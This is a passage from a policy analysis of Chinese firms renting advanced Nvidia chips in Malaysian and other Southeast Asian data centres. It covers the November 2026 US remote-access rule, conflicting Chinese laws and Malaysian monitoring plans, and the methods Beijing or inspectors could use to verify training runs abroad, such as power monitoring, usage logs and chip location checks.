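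### The monitoring law and the missing list

The Megaspeed affair forced Malaysian ministers to explain what they could monitor and what action they could take. According to Teoh, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later he said he could not see what law the government would use to investigate the company if it had bought chips for use in its own data centres.

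Malaysian police opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether smugglers were using the country as a transit point and whether local proxy companies were involved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). A proxy that only rents its chips to someone in Hangzhou would raise a different issue, because the chips never leave Malaysia.

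Johari also announced on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would disclose its operator, its location and how many AI chips they were bringing in. Johari wanted to make sure that restricted chips were used in Malaysia and not re-exported. The government could check this without asking who uses the chips, and the reported disclosures do not include customers.

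The Malaysian government also hopes to check data centers' chip imports against their power consumption. Operators would report both, and a mismatch might reveal that some of the chips were no longer there. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that chips vary in how much power they draw and that the plan lacks physical audits.

If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, they would need about 14 megawatts at full load. Removing 1,000 of them would lower that by 1.4 megawatts. A cluster's consumption can easily vary by more than 1.4 megawatts as jobs start and finish, so the meter would not show the theft. It would be better at showing that a hall declared to hold 10,000 chips was nearly empty.

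On 24 November Johari narrowed the proposal so that data centres would not have to declare chips outside US export controls, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). The narrower rule makes sense if the main aim is to satisfy the US government. A government that wanted to know the total amount of training in Malaysia would want those chips counted too, since many weaker chips can do the work of fewer fast ones.

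By then the United States had issued its new rule on remote access to chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari said local operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule applied to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia's government would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved projects once it received them officially.

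MIDA told operators to avoid the seven companies that Washington had blacklisted over the Megaspeed affair. Tan describes the notice as advice, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) calls it an order. The difference matters legally because an operator that ignored advice would not necessarily break any Malaysian law, but it may have mattered little in practice. DayOne, which risked losing American chips as well as displeasing its host government, dropped Speedmatrix within about ten days of the US listing.

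On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The minister had asked Washington for a list of names. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) says the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. Importers declare their goods to customs, but a tariff code for servers may not distinguish a server with eight H100s from an ordinary one.

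A list from Washington would help Malaysia find the chips, but it would probably name only the buyers. The buyer would be Aolani in the planned ByteDance deal and might be Speedmatrix for the chips in Megaspeed's records. Officials would then have to ask each buyer who rented its machines, and no Malaysian rule in force in early December required data centres to report this without being asked.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan

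Chinese companies have other places to rent chips. The seven blacklisted companies include Megaspeed businesses in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as well as Malaysia. Outside the region, Tencent has its contract with a Japanese cloud company. None of these other four countries appears to require operators to tell the government, as a matter of routine, who finally uses a rented cluster. They differ in what officials learn along the way and what they could demand:

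| Host | What officials learn routinely | What they could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Who is behind new data centres, because the government allocates their capacity | Business records, in a criminal investigation |
| Indonesia | Which companies offer cloud services to users in the country | Access to providers' systems and data, for supervision or law enforcement |
| Thailand | The investor and planned spending, when a project seeks incentives | Logs and user identities that service providers have to keep |
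| Japan | Major contracts that listed companies disclose, not always with the customer's name | Business records, in a criminal investigation |

Among host governments, Singapore's knows the most about who builds data centres, because land and electricity are so scarce there that it chooses between proposals. In 2023 it selected four, including one from a consortium of the operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, so officials knew ByteDance was involved before the project went ahead. They would not learn this way about a start-up that later rented servers in one of the other buildings.

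A 2025 criminal case shows how much Singapore can find out once the police have a reason to look. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up using servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. Because the alleged crime was lying to suppliers, Singapore could bring the case without a register of users, but investigators had to trace the servers one company at a time.

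Indonesian law gives officials broad powers over private companies that provide digital services there. These companies must register with the communications ministry and give officials access to their systems and data for supervision. An official could try to use these powers to find out who was using a cluster outside Jakarta. But the register lists service providers, not their customers, and an operator that rented a whole cluster to one foreign company might argue that it was not offering a service to users in Indonesia.

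Thailand's Board of Investment approves incentives for data centres, so it knows about projects that Chinese groups propose themselves. In January 2025 it approved a plan by TikTok's Singapore company to spend about $3.8 billion on data hosting. Thailand's computer crime law requires service providers to keep connection logs for at least 90 days, along with information that identifies their users. If the law applies to a rented AI cluster, the operator should be able to tell investigators which company held the account. The government doesn't collect these records in advance, and a large training run could finish before anyone asked for them.

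Japan has more experience than its neighbours in controlling sensitive technology, but Tencent's contract did not need approval under those controls. The chips were American and stayed in Japan, and Tencent was buying computing time. Investors in the Japanese company could learn the size of the contract from its announcements, but the public learned from press reports that Tencent was the customer.

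So a Chinese developer gains little secrecy by choosing one of these hosts over another. It gains more by having an intermediary sign the lease, because most of the records identify only whoever holds the contract or account.

### How a host's records could reach Beijing

China can formally seek evidence abroad through treaties on legal assistance in criminal matters. It signed one with Malaysia in 2015 and has similar treaties with Indonesia, Thailand and Japan. Chinese investigators could ask Malaysia to obtain a data centre's contracts or question its staff, but only for a criminal case, and failing to file an overseas investment is usually an administrative matter in China. Malaysia can also refuse to help if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law or if helping would harm its essential interests. A request in a smuggling or fraud case would be much more likely to succeed than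 a request to find out how many chips ByteDance was renting.

Chinese tax officials have a separate channel through which they can ask their foreign counterparts for information that bears on a company's taxes, which might include how much a Malaysian subsidiary paid in rent. Tax agreements normally restrict how the receiving government may use this information, so the Chinese tax bureau could not simply pass it to officials counting chips.

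Informal requests are quicker, because an embassy can telephone a ministry and ministers meet regularly. Johari was in Shenzhen when asking Washington for clarification in November, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari's explanation for not investigating Speedmatrix suggests that a formal request from a foreign government might have changed that decision, and its wording did not limit this to requests from Washington or Singapore. But Malaysia could share only the information it had, which in late 2026 was some tenants' names and the electricity use of whole buildings.

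Beijing would often do better to ask the Chinese tenant for records than to ask the host country. A company that leases a cluster has the contract, the invoices and usually the usage logs, as well as a copy of any declaration the host makes it submit. Officials in Hangzhou can demand these documents from the parent company without involving Malaysia. A new host-country reporting duty could therefore help Beijing even if the host shared nothing, because companies would have to write down facts they might otherwise have left vague.

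Beijing could also learn of the host's questions through the Chinese duty to report foreign demands for data, but only if the operator was Chinese-owned. That duty would not cover a cluster owned by Aolani or YTL.

Some of the information might become public. The News International reports that Malaysia could use the American list to track chip shipments in a public registry. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act already provides for a register of permit holders that the public can inspect, subject to conditions. Chinese authorities could read such a registry too. However, a registry organised by shipment would show the importer and the number of chips but not the training run.

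The host's records would be most useful combined with China's. Records under Malaysia's proposed law would list a site and its chips but not the customer. Chinese officials would learn which developer was using which data centre from an application to export training data, though the application would not list the chips. Someone with both records could match them by address and make a reasonable guess at the size of the cluster. The match would fail if the developer had never applied to export data or if several tenants shared the building.

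### Why a host might refuse

A host government that gave Beijing a list of its data centres' customers would be disclosing confidential information about American, Malaysian and Singaporean companies as well as Chinese ones. Even the Chinese customers might object, especially a founder who had moved to Singapore partly to get out of Beijing's reach. The 2010 bill for Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act includes a clause headed "Information is privileged and confidential", so officials would probably need a legal basis to pass on what companies had told them under the Act.

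American involvement makes it even harder for host countries to share information with Beijing. If Washington gives Malaysia the names of chip buyers, it is unlikely to want Malaysia to pass them on to Beijing, and it could stop supplying names if that happened. Cooperation with the United States has also been uneven. Teoh reports that Singapore said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from US counterparts during its investigation of Megaspeed the year before.

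Host countries also have a commercial reason to collect little information. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of that year, data centres made up 43.9% of all approved investment, up from 0.4% in 2021. If half the existing capacity serves China, a rule that drove Chinese customers away could leave much of it empty. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed.

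The argument for tighter rules is that a data centre without chips earns nothing. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and might remain stalled for up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. One said that no lender would finance a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is one of Nvidia's partners, lost RM5.5 billion in market value in a week. Operators insisted that demand still exceeded supply. If so, they could replace some Chinese customers, provided the chips kept arriving.

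Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has tried to keep both American trade and Chinese investment. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would enforce its export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, which The News International puts at RM233 billion. But he would not accept American conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing in Malaysia. His government therefore has good reason to show Washington that the chips are still in Johor, and much less reason to find out, for Beijing or anyone else, what companies are training on them.

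## When Chinese, host-country and US rules conflict

Until November 2026, a Malaysian data-centre operator could usually satisfy US officials by showing that its Nvidia chips were still in Johor. US officials now also want to know who uses the chips. The user is often a company in China. Chinese law limits what people may tell foreign authorities and lets officials retaliate against foreigners who cut off Chinese customers.

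### The US rule of November 2026

The new US rule took effect on 19 November and is meant to bring remote use of advanced chips into line with the controls on shipping them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, issued the rule, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

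The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a US licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Alibaba's incorporation in the Cayman Islands doesn't exempt it, because the requirement covers companies headquartered in China. Officials will judge applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users.

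The text also requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that Malaysia's permit rule also uses. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is

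12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s,

or about 330 B200s. On the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore low enough to cover clusters far too small for frontier training. It is also much lower than the 10,000 cards in China's draft export catalogue. The clusters described earlier all exceed it:

| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the US limit |
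|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive case | 2,400 H100s, if each server held eight | 3 |
| Tencent's contract in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 108 |

Morrison Foerster explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings that share work as one system. If a data centre begins to supply that much computing power to Chinese groups after the chips arrive, its owner or operator will need a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

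In opinions from 2009 and 2014, US officials said that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When they announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, they also issued guidance on foreign clouds. They warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. They also urged suppliers to check who owned new data-centre customers. Ordinary commercial training could continue. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required recipients to screen their customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The November rule also applies to commercial training,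 even when no military purpose is suspected.

### What operators must check

The official text now requires an operator to carry out "robust due diligence" on its tenants, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in China. The operator has to identify each tenant's ultimate parent and work out how much computing power the operator's linked sites supply to Chinese groups in total. If a tenant claims the exemption for recommender systems, the operator also needs some idea of what the chips are used for.

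Failing to ask questions is a poor defence, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction. Operators may also have to worry about old leases, because the law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable" claims about whether earlier deployments were legal.

The US Entity List, which now includes the seven Megaspeed companies, restricts the supply of US-controlled goods to the companies on it. The US listed three of the seven under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, the group's Indonesian company. Mustaffa reports that US officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies would be involved in diverting advanced hardware. An operator therefore has to check customers' names against the list as well as trace their parent companies.

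### The effect in Malaysia

Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, said operators should comply with the US rule, but his statement did not make it Malaysian law. Malaysia still has reasons to help, because under the US text, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system.

Investors reacted before anyone knew how US officials would treat licence applications. Shares in the engineering contractor MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

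An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that customers had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, so some of those projects may have been speculative from the start. Data centres that run shopping and social media services should be less affected, partly because of the recommender exemption.

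Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with either the United States or China. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion.

### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026 China's State Council issued Order 835 to counter foreign governments' improper use of their laws outside their own territory ("undue extraterritorial jurisdiction"). Together with Order 837, the outbound-investment regulation, it signals that companies may face legal risk in China for obeying a foreign rule, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

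MOFCOM had issued rules with a similar purpose in January 2021, covering foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. Beijing could easily describe the November rule that way, since it may prevent a Hangzhou company from renting machines in Malaysia. Under the 2021 rules, the company has 30 days to report the foreign measure to MOFCOM, which can then issue an order forbidding compliance. Companies may apply for an exemption. If someone obeys the foreign law despite the order, a Chinese company that loses money as a result can sue them in a Chinese court. Order 835 gives the policy greater legal force because it is a State Council regulation.

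Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 applies without such an order. It forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations, and those harmed can sue. A Malaysian operator could argue that the US rule is an ordinary security measure, but a Chinese court would decide whether it was discriminatory.

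### Limits on giving evidence

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids people and organisations in China from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It doesn't name the approving office or set a deadline for the decision. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include administrative regulators, so a cautious lawyer would assume the article covers an investigation by a foreign trade ministry.

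Article 22 of Order 837 applies to people and organisations in China that take part in foreign litigation or arbitration over an outbound investment, or that foreign authorities investigate. Before sending evidence abroad, they must comply with China's rules on state secrets, data, personal information and technology exports, and obtain any approval those rules require. The article adds no approval requirement of its own. Charltons points out that the article applies based on where a person or organisation is located, not their nationality. A Malaysian operator's sales office in Shanghai would therefore have to follow it, even though the operator itself would not.

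### Investigations and countermeasures

Article 23 of Order 837 also lets MOFCOM investigate obstacles that Chinese investors meet in a host country, and the companies and people concerned must cooperate. Chinese officials can then change China's investment policy towards that country or restrict trade with it in goods, technology or services.

Under Article 24, if a foreign government imposes discriminatory restrictions on China in breach of international law or basic norms, China can take corresponding measures against that government. It can also add to a countermeasures list anyone who helped draft, adopt or implement the restrictions. Charltons thinks this could include private companies.

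Foreign companies face a more direct threat under Article 25. One ground for acting against them is breaking off ordinary dealings with Chinese companies in breach of "normal market transaction principles" (Geopolitechs' translation). Officials can stop such a company from trading with China or investing there, and refuse entry to its staff. They can also forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. An operator in Johor might not care about losing access to China, but if half its tenants were Chinese, a ban on dealing with it could make those tenants leave.

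Press accounts of the Megaspeed affair describe no Chinese investigation or countermeasure under these articles against Malaysia or a data centre. Beijing might have had a reason to act when Malaysia issued a notice telling operators to avoid the blacklisted companies, because Washington had also blacklisted Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. But Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands group, so it is unclear whether these articles protect it as a Chinese company or as a Chinese investor's property.

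Beijing also has practical reasons not to punish an operator for obeying US law. Doing so would not get the operator's Chinese tenants a licence, and might make them lose their chips sooner. Officials who want companies to buy Chinese chips may not object strongly to a rule that makes Nvidia's harder to rent.

### A request to name the user

Suppose a Malaysian operator with no Chinese owners leases 4,000 B200s in Johor to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou group. The lease began before November 2026. The cluster is about 12 times the US limit, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February. The operator's server supplier asks it to name the final user. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, then opens an investigation and demands the same information.

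The operator can answer without asking Beijing, because it is outside China, as are its lease, invoices and login records. A confidentiality clause in the lease might make it hesitate to tell the supplier, but such clauses commonly allow disclosures required by law, which should cover MITI's demand. It can probably name the Hangzhou parent too, since large groups' ownership is usually public.

Naming the parent doesn't fit any of the grounds in Article 25 very well. The operator would face a greater difficulty if US officials then refused the licence. At the price of Aolani's cluster, 4,000 B200s would cost about $280 million, so continuing to serve the tenant could expose the operator to a US penalty of more than $500 million. Ending the lease could lead to a lawsuit in China or a ban on dealing with Chinese customers. An operator with no assets in China would have little to fear from the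 lawsuit, but the ban would hurt it if it had other Chinese tenants.

The operator may also not know who the final user is. The Singapore subsidiary might be renting some of the chips to other Chinese companies, and the US rule covers indirect access. Only the subsidiary can say who is using the chips, so the operator passes the question on to it.

The subsidiary is outside China as well and can answer from its files in Singapore. But many such companies have few staff of their own, and if the subsidiary's customer list is on the parent's servers in Hangzhou, someone in China will have to send it. Sending it to MITI requires approval, but sending it to the operator is a commercial disclosure, which Article 36 doesn't mention, though the data export rules may apply if the list contains personal information. The group might be tempted to have the operator pass the list to MITI. If the group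 knew that MITI had asked for the list, Chinese officials could reasonably say that the group had used the operator to get around Article 36.

The Hangzhou parent is in the most difficult legal position. It knows which team is using the chips and for what model, but it needs permission to send those records from China to MITI. If it sends them without approval, the Data Security Law allows a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or up to 5 million yuan with suspension of business or loss of permits in serious cases. The fines are tiny compared with the value of the cluster, but losing a permit to operate in China would be a significant loss. If the parent waits and permission doesn't come by February, the operator may end the lease.

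Employees face a similar problem. An engineer in Hangzhou needs approval from Chinese authorities to send training logs stored there to MITI. A colleague posted to Johor could show Malaysian officials the logs on the rented servers without breaking Article 36, but might be reluctant to, because they could have to explain the decision after returning to China.

### Records in Malaysia and records in China

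Where a document is stored can matter more than what it contains, since the same training log may be free to disclose in Johor and need permission in Hangzhou. For a typical leased cluster, the records might be divided like this:

| Record | Usual location | Chinese permission needed to give it to a foreign authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, rent and deposits | Johor and Singapore, often with a copy in Hangzhou | Only for the Hangzhou copy |
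| Number of chips and electricity use | Johor | No |
| Log-in and network records | Johor | No |
| Training logs | The rented servers, often with a copy in Hangzhou | Only for the Hangzhou copy |
| Project plans and staff records | Hangzhou | Yes |

MITI and US licensing officials could therefore learn the tenant's name and the cluster's size without needing any records from China. The cluster's purpose is harder to establish. If ByteDance said that a cluster only recommended videos, for example, its best proof might be internal engineering records in Beijing. A corporate group can keep copies in Singapore if it wants to be able to answer such questions, or keep the records only in China and tell MITI that it is waiting for approval if it would rather not answer.

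The request would go differently under the other arrangements. If the Hangzhou group owned the data centre, it would be both operator and user and would probably have to report the request for data to the NDRC. In the hard-drive case, the Kuala Lumpur company could truthfully say that its parent was an offshore holding company, and a careful operator would have to keep asking who owned each parent until it reached the one in China. An independent intermediary could show its own lease and ownership, but its dealings with the Chinese customer might be recorded elsewhere or hardly at all. A company that had moved its headquarters and parent to Singapore would fall outside the US test, although operators would still have to ask whether anyone in China controlled it.

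### What Beijing could learn from the dispute

The US rule could help Beijing in the same way a Malaysian reporting duty could. A Chinese tenant will have to tell the operator who its ultimate parent is and perhaps whether it is training models. Chinese officials can then get copies of the tenant's answers from the parent.

China's own rules would create more records. A parent company that asks for permission under Article 36 has to tell Chinese officials that a foreign authority is asking about a cluster they may not have known existed. The duty to report foreign restrictions under the 2021 rules could have a similar effect. If the US rule stops a Hangzhou company from renting chips in Johor, a truthful report to MOFCOM would reveal that the company was trying to rent them.

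Beijing could use Article 23 to learn much more about the computing power Chinese companies lease in Malaysia. MOFCOM could investigate how the US rule affects Chinese investors there and ask the large groups for the size and end date of every lease at risk. The groups would have to cooperate, and would have a reason to answer fully if they wanted the government's help. The list would cover leases of more than 750 H100s, which should include any cluster capable of frontier training. A company could object that the article concerns obstacles in the host country, while this one comes from Washington. MOFCOM could reply that the US rule still harms the company's business in Malaysia.

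The US rule also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to hide their involvement, as stricter checks by Nvidia and its suppliers did in the hard-drive case. A developer in the same position today might look for a local intermediary with no visible Chinese owner, or rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites. Those clusters would be useless for one very large training run, so a developer planning such a run would be more likely to choose an intermediary.

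A company that hides the arrangement from US officials could still tell Chinese officials about it in private. But it might fear a leak, or it might have skipped an investment filing or a data assessment that it would rather not discuss. If it told them nothing, Chinese officials who searched bank payments or data export applications for known data-centre operators would find, at most, an unfamiliar trading company in Kuala Lumpur.

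Which effect is larger will depend heavily on how many licences US officials grant. If well-documented tenants can keep their clusters, the large groups will have good reason to be open, and Beijing will be able to obtain the paperwork. If US officials refuse nearly everyone, a tenant that tells the truth will lose its chips. Some developers will turn to intermediaries, and others will bring their training back to China, where Chinese officials can inspect data centres without Malaysia's permission.

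## Whether Beijing could measure, limit or stop a training run abroad

The Chinese government has not promised that Chinese companies will report large training runs or keep them below a set limit, wherever the chips are. Such a promise could require them to report every run above 10²⁵ operations and carry out none above 10²⁷. Those figures come from proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Two would require a license for training above 10²⁵ operations and ban it above 10²⁷, and another would ban anything above 10²⁴.

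Many more companies could reach the reporting limit than the cap. About 800 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Assuming a B200 rents for $3 an hour, a run of that size costs roughly $9 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10²⁷ operations costs a hundred times as much and would occupy all 36,000 chips in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster for about a year.

The argument that Beijing could keep the promise has five premises:

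1. Officials can identify the Chinese parent behind a training run.
2. They can oblige the parent to report it.
3. They can check the report.
4. Their penalties would hurt.
5. Beijing would want to use them.

### Identifying the parent and making it report

Identifying the parent company behind a training run near the cap should be easy. Only a few groups can spend close to a billion dollars on one run, and nearly all of them depend on business in China. Outbound-investment filings show the chain of ownership down to the company that uses the money, and the US rule of November 2026 requires operators to identify their tenants' ultimate parents.

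Runs near the reporting limit are much harder to identify. The developer in the hard-drive case could have reached 10²⁵ operations in about four months, and its tenant was a Kuala Lumpur company with Malaysian directors. Officials can ask a known parent company what it is training, but they can't trace a run to its parent unless something has drawn their attention to the run. A company that has relocated has no Chinese parent.

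Beijing could quickly require companies to report training runs abroad. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) introduced its registration requirement for AI technology exports on the same day it published the draft controls, and it could issue a similar notice for training runs.

Defining a run would take more care, because developers train models in stages and often start from weights they already have. A company could therefore describe one large run as several small ones. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the operations used to train a model, including any that another subsidiary performed in another country. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

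### Checking a declared run from China

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two jobs: confirming that companies used their declared computing power as they said, and confirming that nobody used undeclared computing power. The six sources of evidence they describe are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect people to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

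Several of these methods require access to the building, which Chinese officials could get in Johor only with Malaysia's consent. But the engineers, the code and usually the finished model are in China, which gives Chinese officials an advantage that most foreign inspectors would lack.

Chinese officials could check part of a declared run without leaving the country. If a company reported using 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, officials could demand copies of the weights saved at intervals, along with the code and data that led from one copy to the next. They could then repeat a short stretch of the training on chips in China and see whether they got nearly the same weights. An exact match is unlikely because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A close match would be good evidence that the company did the work it described, though Baker and colleagues say researchers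 still need ways to catch code and data designed to fool such a test.

Repeating a declared training run can't show whether the company carried out a second one. If the company had rented 12,000 B200s for six months, the chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The declared run might leave 1.1 × 10²⁶ of those unaccounted for, which is eleven times the reporting limit. The company might say that it used them to answer customers' questions, and officials would need evidence about the cluster itself to check that claim.

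### Payments, accounts and staff

When a company buys computing power with money sent from the mainland, Chinese banks, SAFE and the tax bureau hold payment records that show who supplied it and roughly how much the company bought. $100 million could rent a large cluster for a few months or a small one for years, so officials would also need the contract to tell which. The company can keep these records out of China by paying from foreign revenue or through an intermediary.

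A group's audited consolidated accounts include its foreign subsidiaries, even those that investment filings may miss because they belong to a separate branch under a Cayman Islands parent. Accounting rules also generally put a lease of more than a year on the balance sheet if the customer controls a specific asset, so an exclusive cluster might appear there as a lease even if Chinese regulators treated it as a service. But auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a $9 million run would be a very small item in Alibaba's accounts. The accounts also come out months after the end of the year they cover, and would not include chips that an independent company held for the group.

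Chinese border officials have records of staff who travel to Malaysia, but engineers can do most of the work remotely. Officials would learn more by asking engineers separately what they had trained and on how many chips, then comparing the answers. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are in on the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

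A company would struggle to hide a run of 10²⁷ operations from Beijing, since dozens of people in China would probably know about it. A run of 10²⁵ operations would be easier to hide, because four engineers could keep it quiet. A potential whistleblower would also have to believe that officials wanted to hear about training abroad, and officials have so far mostly allowed it.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence and only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. These may be the most useful methods for Beijing, because it can apply both from within China.

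### Usage logs

A data-centre operator's billing logs show how many chips each account used and for how long. More detailed logs record each chip's power, memory use and workload, which can help distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a test by Rahman and Tajdari in which readings taken once a second identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest workloads fell to between 43% and 87%.

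The operator and the tenant may each have a copy of the logs. Chinese officials could demand the tenant's copy, but the tenant could edit it first. Invoices are more reliable evidence because the operator has matching ones, though a Malaysian operator could refuse to show them to Beijing. A tenant that rents whole machines may also control their software, and the operator might then know only that the machines were switched on.

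In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that auditors check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They designed the method for US export officials and rate its effectiveness as medium. Beijing would get the results only if the auditors or the US government shared them.

Companies could also split a run among several operators. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that investigators can detect this if each operator can tell training from other work. Someone would still have to combine the operators' records. Beijing could ask the tenant for its total, but would then be relying on the company it was trying to check.

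### Electricity

A cluster's power use sets an upper limit on how much computing it can have done. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that eight liquid-cooled Nvidia Blackwell chips draw about 15 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would draw nearly 70 megawatts. If the site never drew more than 20 megawatts, the chips could not have been training at full speed. The power company has power-use data for the whole site, and the operator may have data for each hall.

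A faster meter could show whether the chips were training. In a large run, the chips calculate for a fraction of a second and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program to detect this rhythm even as it drifts. Using five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a whole day, the program detected at least 87% of those disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguise increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

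These results come from simulated data centres, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The meter also has to take at least two readings a second and be outside the operator's control. An ordinary smart meter that records every 15 minutes would take one reading in the time this method needs 1,800. Beijing would need the Malaysian government's consent for an inspector to install a faster meter in Johor, or would have to persuade the data centre to install one voluntarily.

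Measuring individual chips is more accurate but requires closer access. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from inference and non-AI work by measuring the power going into a single H200. Inspectors would have to attach probes inside the servers to use this method.

Grid records are more useful for finding computers outside known data centres. Using US data, Parshall estimates that even 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and would usually stand out if they had their own meter. If they were behind a larger customer's meter, inspectors would have to visit in person to find them. In many of Parshall's scenarios, that would take roughly as many inspections as the US workplace-safety agency carries out each year, which is about 30,000. Malaysia's power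 company has some experience with searching meter data, having caught 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. But a Chinese tenant in a Johor data centre is behind the centre's meter, where a high, steady load is normal.

### Counting and locating chips

A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but to make it seem closer they would need another machine to answer in its name, so the chip also needs a secure way to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think officials could introduce it within about a year.

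Internet-based location checks and Nvidia's optional tracking software report only whether a chip is inside its permitted area, according to *5G CATS* (2026). They would not show that someone in Hangzhou was using the chip remotely. Nvidia, exporters and US officials would hold most of the results. Beijing is also unlikely to welcome the technology, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged risks that included location tracking.

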